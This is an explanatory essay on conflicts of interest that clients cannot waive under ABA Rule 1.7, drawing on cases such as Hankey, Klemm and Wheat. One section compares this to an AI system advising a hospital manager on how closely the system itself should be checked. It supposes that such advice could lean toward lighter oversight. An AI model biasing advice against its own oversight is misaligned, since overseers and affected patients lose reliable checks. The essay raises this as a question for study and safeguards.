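# Conflicts of interest that a client cannot waive, and whether an AI's advice on its own oversight is one

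## Conflicts of interest, client consent and the question about AI

Under the rules that govern lawyers, a conflict of interest is a significant risk that a lawyer's other duties or own interests will weaken the advice or work the lawyer owes a client. Such conflicts are common, and usually the lawyer explains the risk, the client agrees to accept it, and the work goes ahead. This agreement is called a waiver because the client gives up a protection the rules provide. Clients cannot waive a small group of conflicts, and a lawyer who has one of these must turn the work down.

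The clearest example of a conflict that clients cannot waive is one lawyer representing both sides of a lawsuit. Suppose a tenant sues her landlord for the return of a $2,000 deposit. He claims that she damaged the flat, and she denies it. They are on decent terms and two lawyers would cost more than the deposit, so they ask a lawyer they both trust to represent them both, and each signs a page accepting the conflict. The lawyer must still refuse, because she would have to argue for the tenant that the flat was in good order and attack that argument for the landlord in front of the same judge. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national professional association of US lawyers, addresses this in *Rule 1.7* of its Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that states adopt with their own changes. Under the rule, consent cannot cure a conflict in which one client brings a claim against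 another client of the same lawyer in the same proceeding.

The facts of the North Dakota Supreme Court's *Disciplinary Board v. Hankey* (2012) come close to this. Blake Hankey represented both the accused and the alleged victim in a case of aggravated assault and terrorizing. They signed the same retainer agreement separately, one in Hankey's office and the other at the correctional centre, because a court order barred contact between them. According to the disciplinary petition, he also had them sign a waiver. Both clients later testified that they were satisfied and did not feel he had injured them. The hearing panel still found a violation, because the clients' interests were "unescapably adverse" and Hankey had taken steps against each of them, but it counted their testimony in his favour when it chose a sanction. The court reprimanded him and ordered him to pay $7,160.26 in costs. *Red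 Flag re Dual Representation*, a short ABA Journal news report on the decision, presents the conflict as one the clients could not waive.

Hankey's case does not exactly match that of the tenant and the landlord. A victim is not a formal party to a prosecution, and North Dakota's conflict rule is worded differently from the ABA's. Hankey was also reprimanded in part for lying to the prosecutor by saying he had cleared the conflict with his law partners.

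### What counts as a conflict

A lawyer can have a conflict without having done anything wrong. In *Klemm v. Superior Court*, a 1977 California appeal, Presiding Justice Brown quoted an older decision saying that the rule restrains dishonest lawyers and also keeps "the honest practitioner" out of a position where he may have to choose between conflicting duties. An honest lawyer in that position may soften a demand or never think to mention an option, and both he and the client may fail to notice. For the same reason, the satisfaction of Hankey's clients could not settle the matter. They could report what he did for them, but they were badly placed to know what a lawyer without a conflict would have done.

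A remote possibility that interests will diverge does not count as a conflict. Under the ABA's official comments to the rule, reprinted in the New Hampshire courts' *Rule 1.7. Conflicts of Interest*, the test is how likely the interests are to diverge and whether, if they do, the difference will materially interfere with the lawyer's independent judgment or close off a course of action that the client reasonably ought to have.

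Rule 1.7(a) covers two forms of conflict. One is direct adversity, in which a lawyer acts for one client against another current client, even if the two matters are unrelated. A lawyer who handles a company's tax affairs may not, without consent, sue that company for another client over a car accident. The drafters were concerned about both clients. The company is likely to feel betrayed, which damages the lawyer's work for it, and the accident victim may reasonably fear that the lawyer will go easy on the company to keep its business. Direct adversity can also arise when a lawyer has to cross-examine one client as a witness in another client's case, or negotiates the sale of a business against a buyer the lawyer represents in an unrelated matter. But a lawyer may generally represent two business rivals in unrelated lawsuits without the consent of either.

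The other form of conflict, material limitation, can exist even when nobody is opposing anybody. It arises if there is a "significant risk" that the lawyer's other responsibilities or interests will materially limit what the lawyer can consider, recommend or carry out for the client. The drafters give the example of several people who hire one lawyer to set up a joint venture. Some terms would benefit one partner at another's expense, and a lawyer who owes loyalty to all of them will find it hard to press for those terms, or even suggest them.

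States set slightly different thresholds. The version of the rule published by the North Carolina State Bar requires only that other responsibilities or interests "may" materially limit the representation, and does not mention a significant risk. That looks like a lower threshold than the ABA's, but the difference is probably smaller in practice because North Carolina's comments also exclude the mere possibility of later harm.

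A material limitation can come from several directions:

- **Other clients, present or past.** The joint venture is an example with present clients. A former client's secrets can have a similar effect, because the lawyer must go on protecting them.
- **Third persons.** A lawyer who is also a trustee, an executor or a company director owes duties in that role, and they may pull against the client's interests. Somebody other than the client may also be paying the fee, in which case the lawyer has a reason to keep the payer happy.
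- **The lawyer's own interests.** A lawyer might be discussing a job with the client's opponent, or sending clients to a business in which the lawyer secretly holds a stake.

Conflicts of the last kind are own-interest conflicts. The ABA includes among them the lawyer whose own conduct in a transaction is "in serious question", and who may therefore find it difficult or impossible to give detached advice about it. It raises a related concern about lawyers who sit on the board of a company they advise, since they may have to advise the company about the actions of its directors, themselves included. If the double role creates a material risk to the lawyer's independent judgment, the ABA says the lawyer should stay off the board or stop acting as the company's lawyer when the conflict arises.

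### Informed consent

A lawyer can resolve most of these conflicts by getting the client's informed consent. Minnesota's rules, following the ABA's, define this as a person's agreement to a proposed course of conduct after the lawyer has adequately explained its material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. According to the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent in the Practice of Law*, the ABA added the term to its conflict rules in 2002, partly because lawyers already knew it from medical cases. The North Carolina State Bar's *Informed Consent Update* explains that in medicine, a patient's consent to a procedure means nothing if the patient does not understand the risks.

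A lawyer who wants consent must therefore explain the risks of the conflict. Two people thinking of sharing a lawyer need to hear how the arrangement could affect the lawyer's loyalty to each of them. They also need to hear about privilege, which normally keeps conversations between lawyer and client out of court. If joint clients later sue each other, privilege will generally not protect what either of them told the shared lawyer. An experienced client, or one with a separate lawyer advising on the waiver, needs less explanation. Silence does not usually count as consent. The ABA requires written confirmation, chiefly to impress on clients how serious the decision is, but in most cases the lawyer must still talk it through with them. Clients may withdraw their consent at any time. A general, open-ended waiver of future conflicts will ordinarily fail, because the client cannot have understood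 risks that nobody had described.

Occasionally a lawyer cannot fully explain a conflict to one client because another client forbids the lawyer to reveal a fact the first would need in order to decide. The lawyer then cannot properly ask the first client to consent.

An Iowa disciplinary case shows how a waiver can fall short. Robert Clauss was collecting overdue rent from a businesswoman, Kay Clark, on behalf of National Management Corporation. He then proposed to represent Clark as well, in a dispute over a covenant not to compete (a promise to stay out of a rival business), so that she could keep trading and pay National from her earnings. As the Iowa Supreme Court recounted, the plan seemed to benefit everyone, and Clauss consulted a lawyer with more experience of ethics cases, who told him to get waivers from both clients. He wrote to Clark, "I am asking you to waive any conflict I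 may have", and reminded her in the same sentence that she owed National money. That sentence disclosed that he had two clients but did not explain how the arrangement might harm her, for instance if he came across information about her income that National would want. Under the court's standard, as summarised in LexPlug's *Iowa Supreme Court Attorney Disciplinary Board v. Clauss Case Brief*, a lawyer must explain the possible harms and pitfalls in detail, as well as disclosing that he acts for both sides.

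In *Klemm*, Dale and Gail Klemm were divorcing and could not afford a lawyer, so a friend, Catherine Bailey, acted for free. With her help they agreed on joint custody of their two children and no child support. The county was paying Gail welfare benefits for the children and wanted Dale to reimburse $25 a month for each child. Bailey had earlier appeared for Gail, so when she appeared for Dale at the hearing, the judge asked Gail whether she still wanted Bailey as her lawyer. Gail said no, then said she did not believe she could represent herself, and then agreed that Bailey could represent Dale. A week later husband and wife each filed a written consent describing the conflict as "purely technical", but the judge refused to let Bailey act.

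On appeal, Brown held that the spouses' consent could be valid, because they agreed with each other on support and their only live dispute was with the county. But he sent the case back because nobody had asked whether the Klemms understood what they had signed. He added that if they had been opposing each other at a contested hearing, their consent would have been "neither intelligent nor informed" as a matter of law, however carefully they had read it.

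The main reason for letting clients accept a conflicted lawyer, according to a comment to the D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.7*, is that clients are entitled to wholehearted representation and should have the chance to judge for themselves whether they will get it. In the Klemms' case, Brown wrote that giving up child support might look foolish from outside, but Gail may have cared more about keeping the peace between Dale and the children. A court that insisted on separate lawyers would also have made a couple who could not afford one lawyer find two. The D.C. Bar traces client waiver, as an alternative to automatic disqualification, to a canon of ethics that the ABA adopted in 1908.

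### When the lawyer may not ask

A conflict is non-consentable if the lawyer may neither ask the client to consent to it nor act on consent the client offers. Courts also call such conflicts "nonwaivable" or "unwaivable". The ban on asking matters because a client who is asked will tend to assume that agreeing is reasonable. The ABA's drafters have the lawyer identify the client, determine whether a conflict exists, decide whether consent can cure it, and only then speak to the client about consent. New Hampshire's ethics committee notes that a court can later review the lawyer's decision about whether consent can cure the conflict. Under Rule 1.7(b), consent counts only if the lawyer reasonably believes that competent and diligent work is possible, no other law forbids the representation, and the clients are not bringing claims against each other before the same tribunal (a court or other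 body that makes binding decisions).

### The question about AI systems

Some of the questions people ask AI systems are about the systems themselves. A hospital might use an AI system to draft discharge letters, with a doctor checking each letter before it goes out. The manager responsible for the system might ask it whether doctors could skip checking the routine letters, how often to test it, or which patient records it should be able to open. These are questions about oversight, which is how the people responsible for an AI system test, monitor, correct, restrict and shut down the system. The system's answers bear on how closely people will check it.

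In the comparison with lawyers, the AI system is the lawyer. The manager is the client, because she asked for the advice and will act on it. The patients are the affected public. They will bear most of the harm if the checks become too loose, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. The question is whether the manager can consent to the system's stake in the answer, as a client can consent to an ordinary conflict once somebody has explained it. If she cannot, people might bar AI systems from giving such advice, limit them to part of the job (such as listing the arguments while a person makes the recommendation), or let them advise under safeguards.

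No bar rule answers this question, because bar rules bind lawyers, not software. Recent guidance on AI also places the duties on lawyers. Colorado's amended rules, described in Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct*, hold a lawyer who uses AI responsible for any violation that results. The Alabama State Bar's opinion, described in the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), says that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers stay responsible for the finished work. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise address the lawyers who use the tools. The Florida Bar has gone furthest towards restricting what the software does. Its proposed advisory opinion, reported by Robert (2026) in *Florida Bar takes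 aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, would keep AI agents from taking depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiating claims or doing anything else that requires a lawyer's own judgment. Even that proposal concerns legal work, which the hospital manager is not asking for.

The comparison is therefore an argument by analogy, and it is weak in places. A lawyer owes the client a duty of loyalty that courts enforce, and Hankey received a reprimand and a bill for breaching the conflict rule. No court can reprimand an AI system, so any sanction would have to fall on the people who build or deploy it. It is also disputable whether an AI system has interests of its own, like a lawyer's interest in keeping a job or a reputation.

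That dispute may matter less than it appears to. Under Rule 1.7, a conflict depends on the risk to the advice, whatever the adviser's motives, and that risk can come from a third person as well as from the adviser. An AI system's advice could be biased towards lighter oversight because of how its developer trained it, whether or not the system wants anything. The developer may also earn more when customers spend less on supervision, which would make it somewhat like an outsider who pays a lawyer's fee. The analogy cannot show whether AI systems are biased in this way, which is an empirical question.

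## The three conditions that must hold before consent counts

Under the American Bar Association's Rule 1.7(b), a client's consent, even in a signed waiver, counts only if three other conditions hold. They concern the quality of the lawyer's work, prohibitions in other law, and claims between clients.

A lawyer cannot check the conditions until she knows who her clients are, and sometimes that is unclear. The ABA's comments to the rule, which the North Carolina State Bar publishes with small changes, include examples. A company's lawyer does not automatically represent its parent or subsidiaries. When a lawyer helps settle an estate, some authorities treat the executor as the client, and others treat the estate and its beneficiaries as the client. Once she knows who her clients are, the lawyer has to look for conflicts, and the drafters expect her firm to have reasonable procedures for finding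 them. If she misses a conflict because the firm has no such procedures, she is not excused by her ignorance.

### Competent and diligent work for each client

Under the New Jersey Courts' *Rules of Professional Conduct*, which use the ABA's phrase, a lawyer "reasonably believes" something only if she actually believes it and the circumstances make the belief reasonable. Reasonableness is judged objectively, by the standard of a prudent and competent lawyer. A lawyer therefore fails the test if she takes on both sides of a deal while privately doubting that she can serve them both. She also fails if she is completely confident in her own fairness but a prudent lawyer who knew the same facts would not be. Overconfidence is probably the more common failing, since a lawyer who wants the work will seldom doubt herself.

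The drafters judge how far a conflict might limit a lawyer's work outside court by how long and how close her relationship with the clients has been, what she will be doing for them, how likely they are to disagree, and how much harm the conflict would probably do. A lawyer may not represent several parties to a negotiation if their interests are "fundamentally antagonistic", but she may represent clients who broadly want the same thing and differ on some points. If the clients are already hostile to each other, the North Carolina State Bar describes the chances of serving them all adequately as "not very good". If a bitter lawsuit or negotiation between them is coming, the lawyer may not represent them together.

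The lawyer has to make this judgment for each client separately. If a shared lawyer would serve one client well but not the other, she cannot act for both, even if the first client is happy with the arrangement.

### Work that other law forbids

The condition about other law covers prohibitions from outside the conduct rules, so it varies from place to place. These prohibitions apply regardless of how well the lawyer thinks she could do the work. In some states, one lawyer may not defend two people accused in the same death-penalty case, even if both agree. Federal criminal statutes bar former government lawyers from some kinds of work, even if their former agency consents.

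### Claims between clients in the same proceeding

The lawyer's ability is also irrelevant when one client has a claim against another in the same proceeding. A skilled and careful lawyer might present both the tenant's and the landlord's side of their $2,000 dispute well, but she would still have to refuse. The drafters base this ban on an "institutional interest" in having each client's position vigorously developed, so they made it apply in every such proceeding, unlike the test of competent and diligent work, which is applied case by case.

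Maine's rule (*Me. R. Prof. Cond. 1.7*) marks the difference by putting legal prohibitions and claims between clients in a separate paragraph, which opens with the words "Under no circumstances".

This ban covers only a lawyer who represents both opponents in the same proceeding. A lawyer who sues a client whom another lawyer is defending has a conflict of direct adversity, which consent can often cure. The ban also doesn't apply to co-plaintiffs or co-defendants who share a lawyer, as long as neither makes a claim against the other. For criminal co-defendants, however, the drafters advise lawyers to refuse joint representation in all but unusual cases.

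The ban also applies only to proceedings before a tribunal. New Jersey's definition, which resembles the ABA's, covers courts, arbitrators, and any agency or legislative body in which a neutral official hears the parties and gives a binding legal judgment. A mediator cannot impose a result, so the ban does not stop a lawyer from representing both sides at a mediation. But people who need a mediator are often too far apart to share a lawyer, and then the lawyer fails the test of competent and diligent work.

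Even a fixed category requires some judgment in borderline cases. The drafters say that whether two clients are "aligned directly against each other" depends on the context of the proceeding. The Klemms, whose case arose under California law, were on opposite sides of a divorce but not of the dispute about child support.

### Two siblings and a garden centre

Ruth and Daniel each own half of a garden centre that their mother left them. Ruth runs it, and Daniel teaches in another city and takes a share of the profits. They have used the same lawyer for years.

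The lawyer is handling Ruth's house purchase and Daniel's dispute with his school over sick pay. Nothing she does for one affects the other, so she has no conflict and needs no consent. That would change if Ruth asked her to sue Daniel over an old loan while the sick-pay dispute was still open, because she would be acting against a current client. Ruth and Daniel could consent to this, provided the lawyer reasonably believed she could still serve each well. The ban on claims between clients would not apply, because Daniel would have a different lawyer in the loan case.

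Some years later Daniel wants a steadier income and less to do with the business. He and Ruth agree that he will give up his vote in return for a fixed yearly payment, and they ask the lawyer to draw up the terms. The lawyer now has a conflict, since a larger payment to Daniel leaves less for Ruth and she cannot press for either of them. But Daniel and Ruth are on good terms and want the same overall result. The drafters expressly approve of one lawyer working out the financial reorganisation of a business in which several clients have an interest. The lawyer can reasonably believe she will do the job properly, no law forbids it, and neither client is suing the other, so she may ask for consent.

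In that conversation she has to explain the conflict and how sharing a lawyer will affect them. She will not be on either sibling's side in the way a lawyer normally is, so each of them may have to take more responsibility for their own decisions. She will tell each sibling whatever the other tells her about the deal. If they fall out, she will ordinarily have to stop acting for both, and they will have to pay two new lawyers to start again.

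The friendly reorganisation could still fail the test. Ruth keeps the accounts, and if Daniel needs someone to challenge her figures, the lawyer may be able to serve Ruth properly but not him. Or Daniel might tell the lawyer that a supermarket chain has offered to buy the land, but forbid her to tell Ruth. Ruth cannot judge the risk of sharing a lawyer without knowing about the offer, so the lawyer cannot properly ask her to accept that risk. The California Lawyers Association lists this among the conflicts that clients cannot waive because informed consent is unobtainable, along with cases where the client is incapable of consenting.

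Suppose the reorganisation goes ahead, and two years later the payments fall behind. Ruth offers Daniel $300,000 for his half, but he wants $550,000. Each accuses the other of cheating, and Daniel has mentioned court. They both still trust the lawyer and offer to sign a waiver if she will settle the price for them. She must refuse, even though no tribunal is involved yet and the ban on claims between clients therefore does not apply. She cannot do competent and diligent work for both, because any argument for one client's price would harm the other. ICSC's *Count on Consent*, a set of seminar materials, describes a similar risk in a deal between two companies. If the deal goes badly for one company, that company may claim that the lawyer "pulled his punches" to help the other.

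Daniel then sues Ruth for the missing payments. The fixed ban now applies, so the lawyer has no judgment left to make. She would have to refuse to represent both of them even if only $500 were at stake and they were polite to each other again. The same would be true if they had taken the dispute to an arbitrator. She also couldn't drop Daniel and keep representing Ruth in the same matter unless he gave informed consent, confirmed in writing, because the rules on former clients would then protect him.

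### When the client is a public body

The siblings could consent to the reorganisation because they were private clients. The ABA notes that court decisions in some states limit the power of a town or other government body to consent to a conflict, and it treats these limits as an example of prohibition by other law. New Jersey's conduct rules ban such consent completely. The state's version of Rule 1.7 lets clients consent after full disclosure but adds that "a public entity cannot consent to any such representation".

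Private clients can waive a conflict in writing but public entities cannot, as the New Jersey Supreme Court confirmed in *In re Supreme Court Advisory Committee on Professional Ethics Opinion No. 697*. A garden centre could therefore accept an arrangement that a town council could not accept on the same facts.

New Jersey had this policy before it adopted its present rules in 1984. An ethics opinion printed in the New Jersey Law Journal quotes a comment from that year, which gave the purpose as "to preserve New Jersey's rule" on government agencies. The New Jersey Division of Law, which hires private firms to work for the state, told them not to request or expect a waiver. It linked its conflict policy to its duty to protect the public interest and to public confidence in the legal system.

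Lawyers for public bodies have the same duties over conflicts of interest as other lawyers (State of New Jersey, 2019). Because their clients cannot waive a conflict, they have a strong reason to settle who the client is. If two agencies are separate clients with opposed interests, neither can waive the conflict, but if the lawyer represents only one of them, there may be no conflict between clients. The New Jersey Supreme Court offered some guidance in 1992, when it called the state "so varied, so multifaceted, so extensive" that treating it as a single client would be unrealistic.

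Since April 2025, some public clients have had a temporary exception to the ban. The New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order* (2025) allows the Attorney General to waive conflicts for that office's clients during a two-year trial that ends on 31 March 2027. The text of the ban has not changed, and the New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Action on the 2024-2026 Report* (2026) announces amendments to two other conduct rules but none to Rule 1.7. The trial does not appear to help a town that uses its own lawyer, because the town is not a client of the Attorney General.

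The New Jersey State Bar Association (2024) supported the trial because it had heard that conflicts often kept private firms from representing public entities, which made it hard for the Attorney General's office to find effective representation. It also believed that New Jersey was the only state where public entities could not waive conflicts. That can be true only of a complete ban, since the ABA's drafters mention limits on government consent in "some states".

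A town's lawyer can also face a conflict that would be hard to manage even without the ban. In October 2025 New Jersey's ethics committee considered a lawyer who wanted to be both a town's chief legal officer and general counsel of the regional fire and rescue service the town belonged to. The member towns shared the cost of the service, and a committee of their representatives decided how to spend the money. According to the New Jersey Courts' *Advisory Committee on Professional Ethics (ACPE) Opinion 749*, the lawyer could not advise the fire service on which firehouses to close while owing the town a duty to argue for keeping its own open. The ethics committee held that this was a structural conflict "that cannot be waived".

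The committee acknowledged that automatic bans of this kind had fallen out of favour in New Jersey. It usually prefers a lawyer to step aside from particular decisions, so it had once let an assistant lawyer for a county sit on a town council in the same county. But it reasoned that the interests of the town and the fire service would overlap too regularly for stepping aside to be enough. The opinion went on appeal to the New Jersey Supreme Court, where Spengler (2026) defended it for the Attorney General's office in *Brief on Behalf of the Advisory Committee on Professional Ethics*.

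### Consent given in advance

Large law firms often ask new clients to accept conflicts that have not arisen yet, so that they can act against those clients in other matters. In Formal Opinion 05-436 (2005), the ABA's ethics committee considered whether a client can consent to future conflicts that the lawyer cannot specify when asking. The committee concluded that the revised Model Rules gave lawyers more latitude to seek such waivers, according to ABA Journal's *Looking Ahead*.

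Under the ABA's comments, an open-ended advance waiver is more likely to be valid if the client regularly uses this kind of lawyer, has a separate lawyer's advice on the waiver, and consents only to conflicts unrelated to the current work. The Association of Corporate Counsel, the trade body for company lawyers, objected to this approach even though company lawyers are among the most experienced clients. It told California's rule-makers that it preferred their state's treatment of advance waivers.

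A California case shows how an advance waiver can fail between experienced parties. The law firm Sheppard Mullin represented J-M Manufacturing, a pipe maker, in a lawsuit under an agreement that broadly waived present and future conflicts. The firm was also doing unrelated work for one of J-M's opponents in the lawsuit, a public water agency. When J-M found out, it refused to pay the rest of its bill, and the firm sued for the money. The ABA/BNA Lawyers' Manual on Professional Conduct (2018) reports that Sheppard Mullin, backed by several national law firms, relied on the waiver. The California Supreme Court held that J-M had not given informed consent, because the firm knew about its work for the water agency and had not told J-M.

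Even with full disclosure, an advance waiver is ineffective if the conflict that later arises is non-consentable, according to the ABA. Suppose Ruth and Daniel had signed a clause during the friendly reorganisation that let the lawyer go on acting for both of them whatever happened. The clause would have had no effect once they were fighting over the price, because they could not have consented to that conflict even then.

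A clause that let her drop Daniel and continue for Ruth would be less hopeless, because she would then have only one client in the dispute. But the dispute would concern the business on which she had advised them both, and an inexperienced client like Daniel might not have understood what he was agreeing to.

### How the ABA's test developed

Canon 6 of the 1908 Canons of Professional Ethics called it unprofessional to represent conflicting interests without the "express consent of all concerned" given after full disclosure. The Canons did not list any conflicts that clients could not waive.

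The ABA added a limit in its Model Code of Professional Responsibility, adopted in 1969. Under Disciplinary Rule 5-105(C), a lawyer could represent several clients with their consent only if it was "obvious" that he could adequately represent each one. Read literally, this would have ruled out any arrangement on which careful lawyers might disagree, and the reorganisation of the garden centre could well have failed the test. It was also unclear whether the Code restricted a lawyer from representing clients with conflicting interests in unrelated matters, as in Ruth's claim over the loan. The ABA did not explicitly say that it did until 1982.

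The Model Rules replaced the Code in 1983 and changed the standard from "obvious" to "reasonably believes". A comment added that a lawyer could not properly ask for consent if a "disinterested lawyer", meaning one with no stake in the matter, would conclude that the client should not agree. That test depended on whether the client's choice was wise. A careful outsider might have told Gail Klemm to find her own lawyer before she gave up child support, even if Catherine Bailey could represent her well. On a strict reading of the comment, Bailey then could not properly have asked for Gail's consent, even though Gail wanted to keep the peace.

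In 2002 the ABA dropped the "disinterested lawyer" test and gave Rule 1.7(b) its present form. The new test is whether the lawyer can represent the client competently and diligently, which leaves the client freer to make a choice that others would advise against. The ABA also moved the ban on representing opposing parties in litigation from a comment into the rule itself. According to *House of Delegates Approves the Ethics 2000 Report*, an article comparing the new rules with Colorado's, the ABA adopted new definitions of "confirmed in writing" and "written" at the same time.

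The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, had published a similar test two years earlier in section 122 of its *Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers*. Restatements are summaries of the law that courts often consult, though they do not bind anyone. Section 122 also refuses effect to consent in three situations, and its wording differs from the ABA's in each case except prohibition by law:

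| | ABA Rule 1.7(b) | Restatement section 122 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | The lawyer reasonably believes that she can provide competent and diligent representation | Consent fails if adequate representation is "not reasonably likely" |
| Other law | The law does not prohibit the representation | The same |
| Claims between clients | No claim by one client against another in the same litigation or other proceeding before a tribunal | No claim by one client against the other in the same litigation |

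The Institute's test does not depend on what the lawyer believes. A lawyer who doubted herself but was in fact likely to do adequate work would pass it and fail the ABA's. Such lawyers must be rare, so the two tests should give the same result in most cases. The Institute's ban on representing clients with claims against each other looks narrower than the ABA's, since it mentions litigation but not other tribunals. An arbitration between Ruth and Daniel might therefore fall outside the ban, but one lawyer could hardly do adequate work for both of them there.

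The Institute also defines conflicts differently. As the practice-guide chapter *Conflicts of Interest* points out, it treats direct adversity and material limitation as a single kind of conflict. The Institute's commentary on section 122 also uses a disinterested-lawyer test, but asks whether that lawyer would judge the representation inadequate. The commentary adds that courts have rarely found a conflict non-consentable when the client was used to dealing with lawyers and had independent advice. When courts did refuse to honour a client's consent, the client was often inexperienced, and the facts suggested that nobody had properly explained the risk or that the client could not appreciate it.

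## Opposing parties and co-defendants: when the court overrides consent

When Daniel sues Ruth over the missing payments from the garden centre, almost anything a lawyer does to help one of them hurts the other. Suppose the bookkeeper remembers that Ruth decided to hold back the payments and that Daniel said he could wait. Daniel's lawyer would ask him about Ruth's decision, and Ruth's lawyer would ask about Daniel's remark. A lawyer acting for both would have to choose whom to help. Keeping the bookkeeper out of court would also favour one sibling, because one of them probably needs his evidence more.

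The judge would be worse off too. American judges do little investigating themselves and rely on each side to find evidence and attack the weak points in the other's case. A lawyer who prepared both cases might leave a weak point alone to spare one of her clients, and the judge would probably never learn of it.

### The District of Columbia's ban

The District of Columbia forbids a lawyer from arguing opposing sides of the same matter, even if the clients consent. Its conflict rule, as the D.C. Bar published it in 2015, begins, "A lawyer shall not advance two or more adverse positions in the same matter." The drafters imposed the ban to preserve confidence in the adversary process and the administration of justice. Clients cannot waive that interest because it belongs to the courts and the public.

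The ban is broader than the ABA's because it applies to any type of legal work, whether or not a tribunal is involved. When Ruth and Daniel disagreed over the price of his half, the ABA's rule left their lawyer to judge whether she could serve them both. In Washington, she could not have served both once the work required her to argue for both prices. The ban also covers positions that a lawyer takes on her own behalf or for an association she belongs to.

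However, the ban depends on the positions the lawyer has to argue, so two clients who disagree about part of a case may still share a lawyer for the rest. Suppose a customer slips at the garden centre and sues both siblings. Ruth and Daniel agree that the floor was safe, but if they lose, each will want the other to pay. One lawyer may defend them both on the floor's safety. She may then represent one of them on the damages, with the consent the rules require, if the other hires a separate lawyer. Confidential information she learned during the first part could still prevent this. The drafters also allow one lawyer to act for both spouses in some uncontested divorces, where the spouses are only formally opponents.

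Other places have drawn the line differently. *Waiving Conflicts of Interest*, a 1998 essay by the law professor Fred Zacharias, explains that Oregon at the time refused to recognise consent whenever a lawyer had a duty to argue for something on behalf of one client and to oppose it on behalf of another. California's rule put no limit on the conflicts that clients could waive, but the state's courts suggested limits, including in *Klemm*.

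### Why co-defendants are harder to classify

The ban on representing opponents does not stop criminal co-defendants from sharing a lawyer. Sharing can help them, because a single lawyer will not have one defendant blame the other. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that "a common defense often gives strength against a common attack".

The danger is clear in plea bargaining. Zacharias describes an alleged drug kingpin and his lieutenant who both hire their organisation's regular lawyer. If prosecutors offer the lieutenant a short sentence for testifying against the kingpin, the lawyer cannot advise him to accept without harming the kingpin. If she advises him to refuse, he cannot tell whether she is protecting him or the kingpin.

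In *United States v. Curcio* (1982), Judge Amalya Kearse of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, described the conflicts a shared lawyer can face later in a criminal case. At trial, the lawyer may have to decide whether to cross-examine a witness who helps one client and hurts the other, or whether one client should testify while the other stays silent. At sentencing, the best argument for one client may be that the other was in charge. Kearse called these dangers "insidious" because it is often unclear whether a lawyer held back for good tactical reasons or because of the conflict.

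Judges also have to consider the Sixth Amendment, which gives a criminal defendant the right to a lawyer's help. Courts have held that this includes a right to a lawyer without conflicts and, within limits, a right to the lawyer of his choice. If the lawyer he wants has a conflict, he cannot have both. Kearse thought that the defendant should normally decide which mattered more to him. She reasoned that because a defendant may conduct his own defence, he may also give up his right to a separate lawyer, provided he understands what he is doing.

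### *Wheat v. United States*

Six years later, in *Wheat v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court gave trial judges wide discretion to refuse such a waiver. Prosecutors had accused Mark Wheat of storing and passing on marijuana for a large distribution ring in southern California. Two other alleged members, Juvenal Gomez-Barajas and Javier Bravo, shared a lawyer, Eugene Iredale. Iredale had won Gomez-Barajas an acquittal on drug charges and negotiated a plea deal for tax evasion and illegal importation. Bravo had pleaded guilty to transporting about 2,400 pounds of marijuana. Two court days before his trial, Wheat asked for Iredale to represent him too, and all three men agreed to waive any conflict.

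The government objected that Iredale might have to cross-examine one of his own clients, because it wanted Bravo to testify at Wheat's trial. It also said that the court had not yet accepted Gomez-Barajas's plea deal, and that if the deal fell through, prosecutors would probably call Wheat as a witness against him. Wheat answered that both possibilities were far-fetched, since Bravo would say only that he did not know Wheat. The trial judge said of the conflict, "I don't think it can be waived." Wheat went to trial with his original lawyer and was convicted.

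The Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a court must presume in favour of the defendant's chosen lawyer, but that an actual conflict or "a serious potential for conflict" can overcome that presumption. He gave trial judges "substantial latitude" in deciding whether the potential was serious enough, and accepted that another judge might have reached the opposite conclusion about Iredale with equal justification.

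Rehnquist gave several reasons for not leaving the choice to the defendants. Federal courts have their own interest in seeing that lawyers follow ethical standards and that trials look fair to the public. A judge also has to decide before the trial, when hardly anyone knows what the witnesses will say, and one unexpected document can put two defendants' interests in conflict. Even experienced lawyers find such risks hard to predict, and harder still to explain to a client. Rehnquist added that the lawyers most willing to obtain waivers may be the least careful about explaining them.

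He also acknowledged that trial judges want their rulings to survive an appeal. If a judge lets co-defendants share a lawyer and the defence suffers, a convicted defendant may appeal on the ground that his lawyer was ineffective. If the judge refuses, the defendant may appeal because he was denied the lawyer he wanted. A waiver did not reliably protect the ruling, because some appeals courts had been willing to hear claims of ineffective counsel from defendants who had waived the conflict.

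Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, accepted that a judge may sometimes reject a defendant's choice of lawyer. But he thought the government should have to show that a serious conflict was likely, and that appeals courts should examine the trial judge's conclusion closely. He found the supposed conflict in Wheat's case very weak. Nobody had given a reason to expect the court to reject Gomez-Barajas's plea deal, and the court later accepted it. Bravo testified at Wheat's trial but never mentioned Wheat, and Wheat's lawyer did not cross-examine him. Marshall argued that all of this was predictable when the judge ruled. Wheat had asked for Iredale either to replace his existing lawyer or to join him, so Marshall also suggested a less drastic solution, which was to add Iredale to the team and keep him away from Bravo's testimony.

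Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, agreed with the majority that trial judges need wide latitude, but thought this one had exceeded it. He called the majority's view of a defendant's right to choose a lawyer "paternalistic". Wheat had another lawyer, who had advised him about the waiver and would have stayed throughout the trial.

### Can prosecutors manufacture a conflict?

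A prosecutor who can remove a defence lawyer by pointing to a conflict has a reason to look for one, and perhaps to create one. Wheat accused the government of doing this, and Marshall thought the accusation plausible. The prosecutor decided to call Bravo as a witness only after learning that Wheat wanted Iredale as his lawyer. He then arranged for Bravo to testify in exchange for a recommendation that Bravo's sentence be reduced. The prosecutor also had reason to avoid facing Iredale, who the trial judge said had done "a fantastic job" for Gomez-Barajas.

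Rehnquist replied that trial judges are "undoubtedly aware of this possibility" and must take it into account with everything else. But he did not say how a judge should recognise a manufactured conflict, or what the prosecutor should have to prove. The judge in Wheat's case does not seem to have looked closely for one, since he said that the government's written account left him with "no choice". Marshall's proposals would not have removed the prosecutor's incentive to manufacture a conflict either, but they would have made it harder to act on. A judge who had to make findings about Bravo's likely testimony might have noticed that it had little to do with Wheat.

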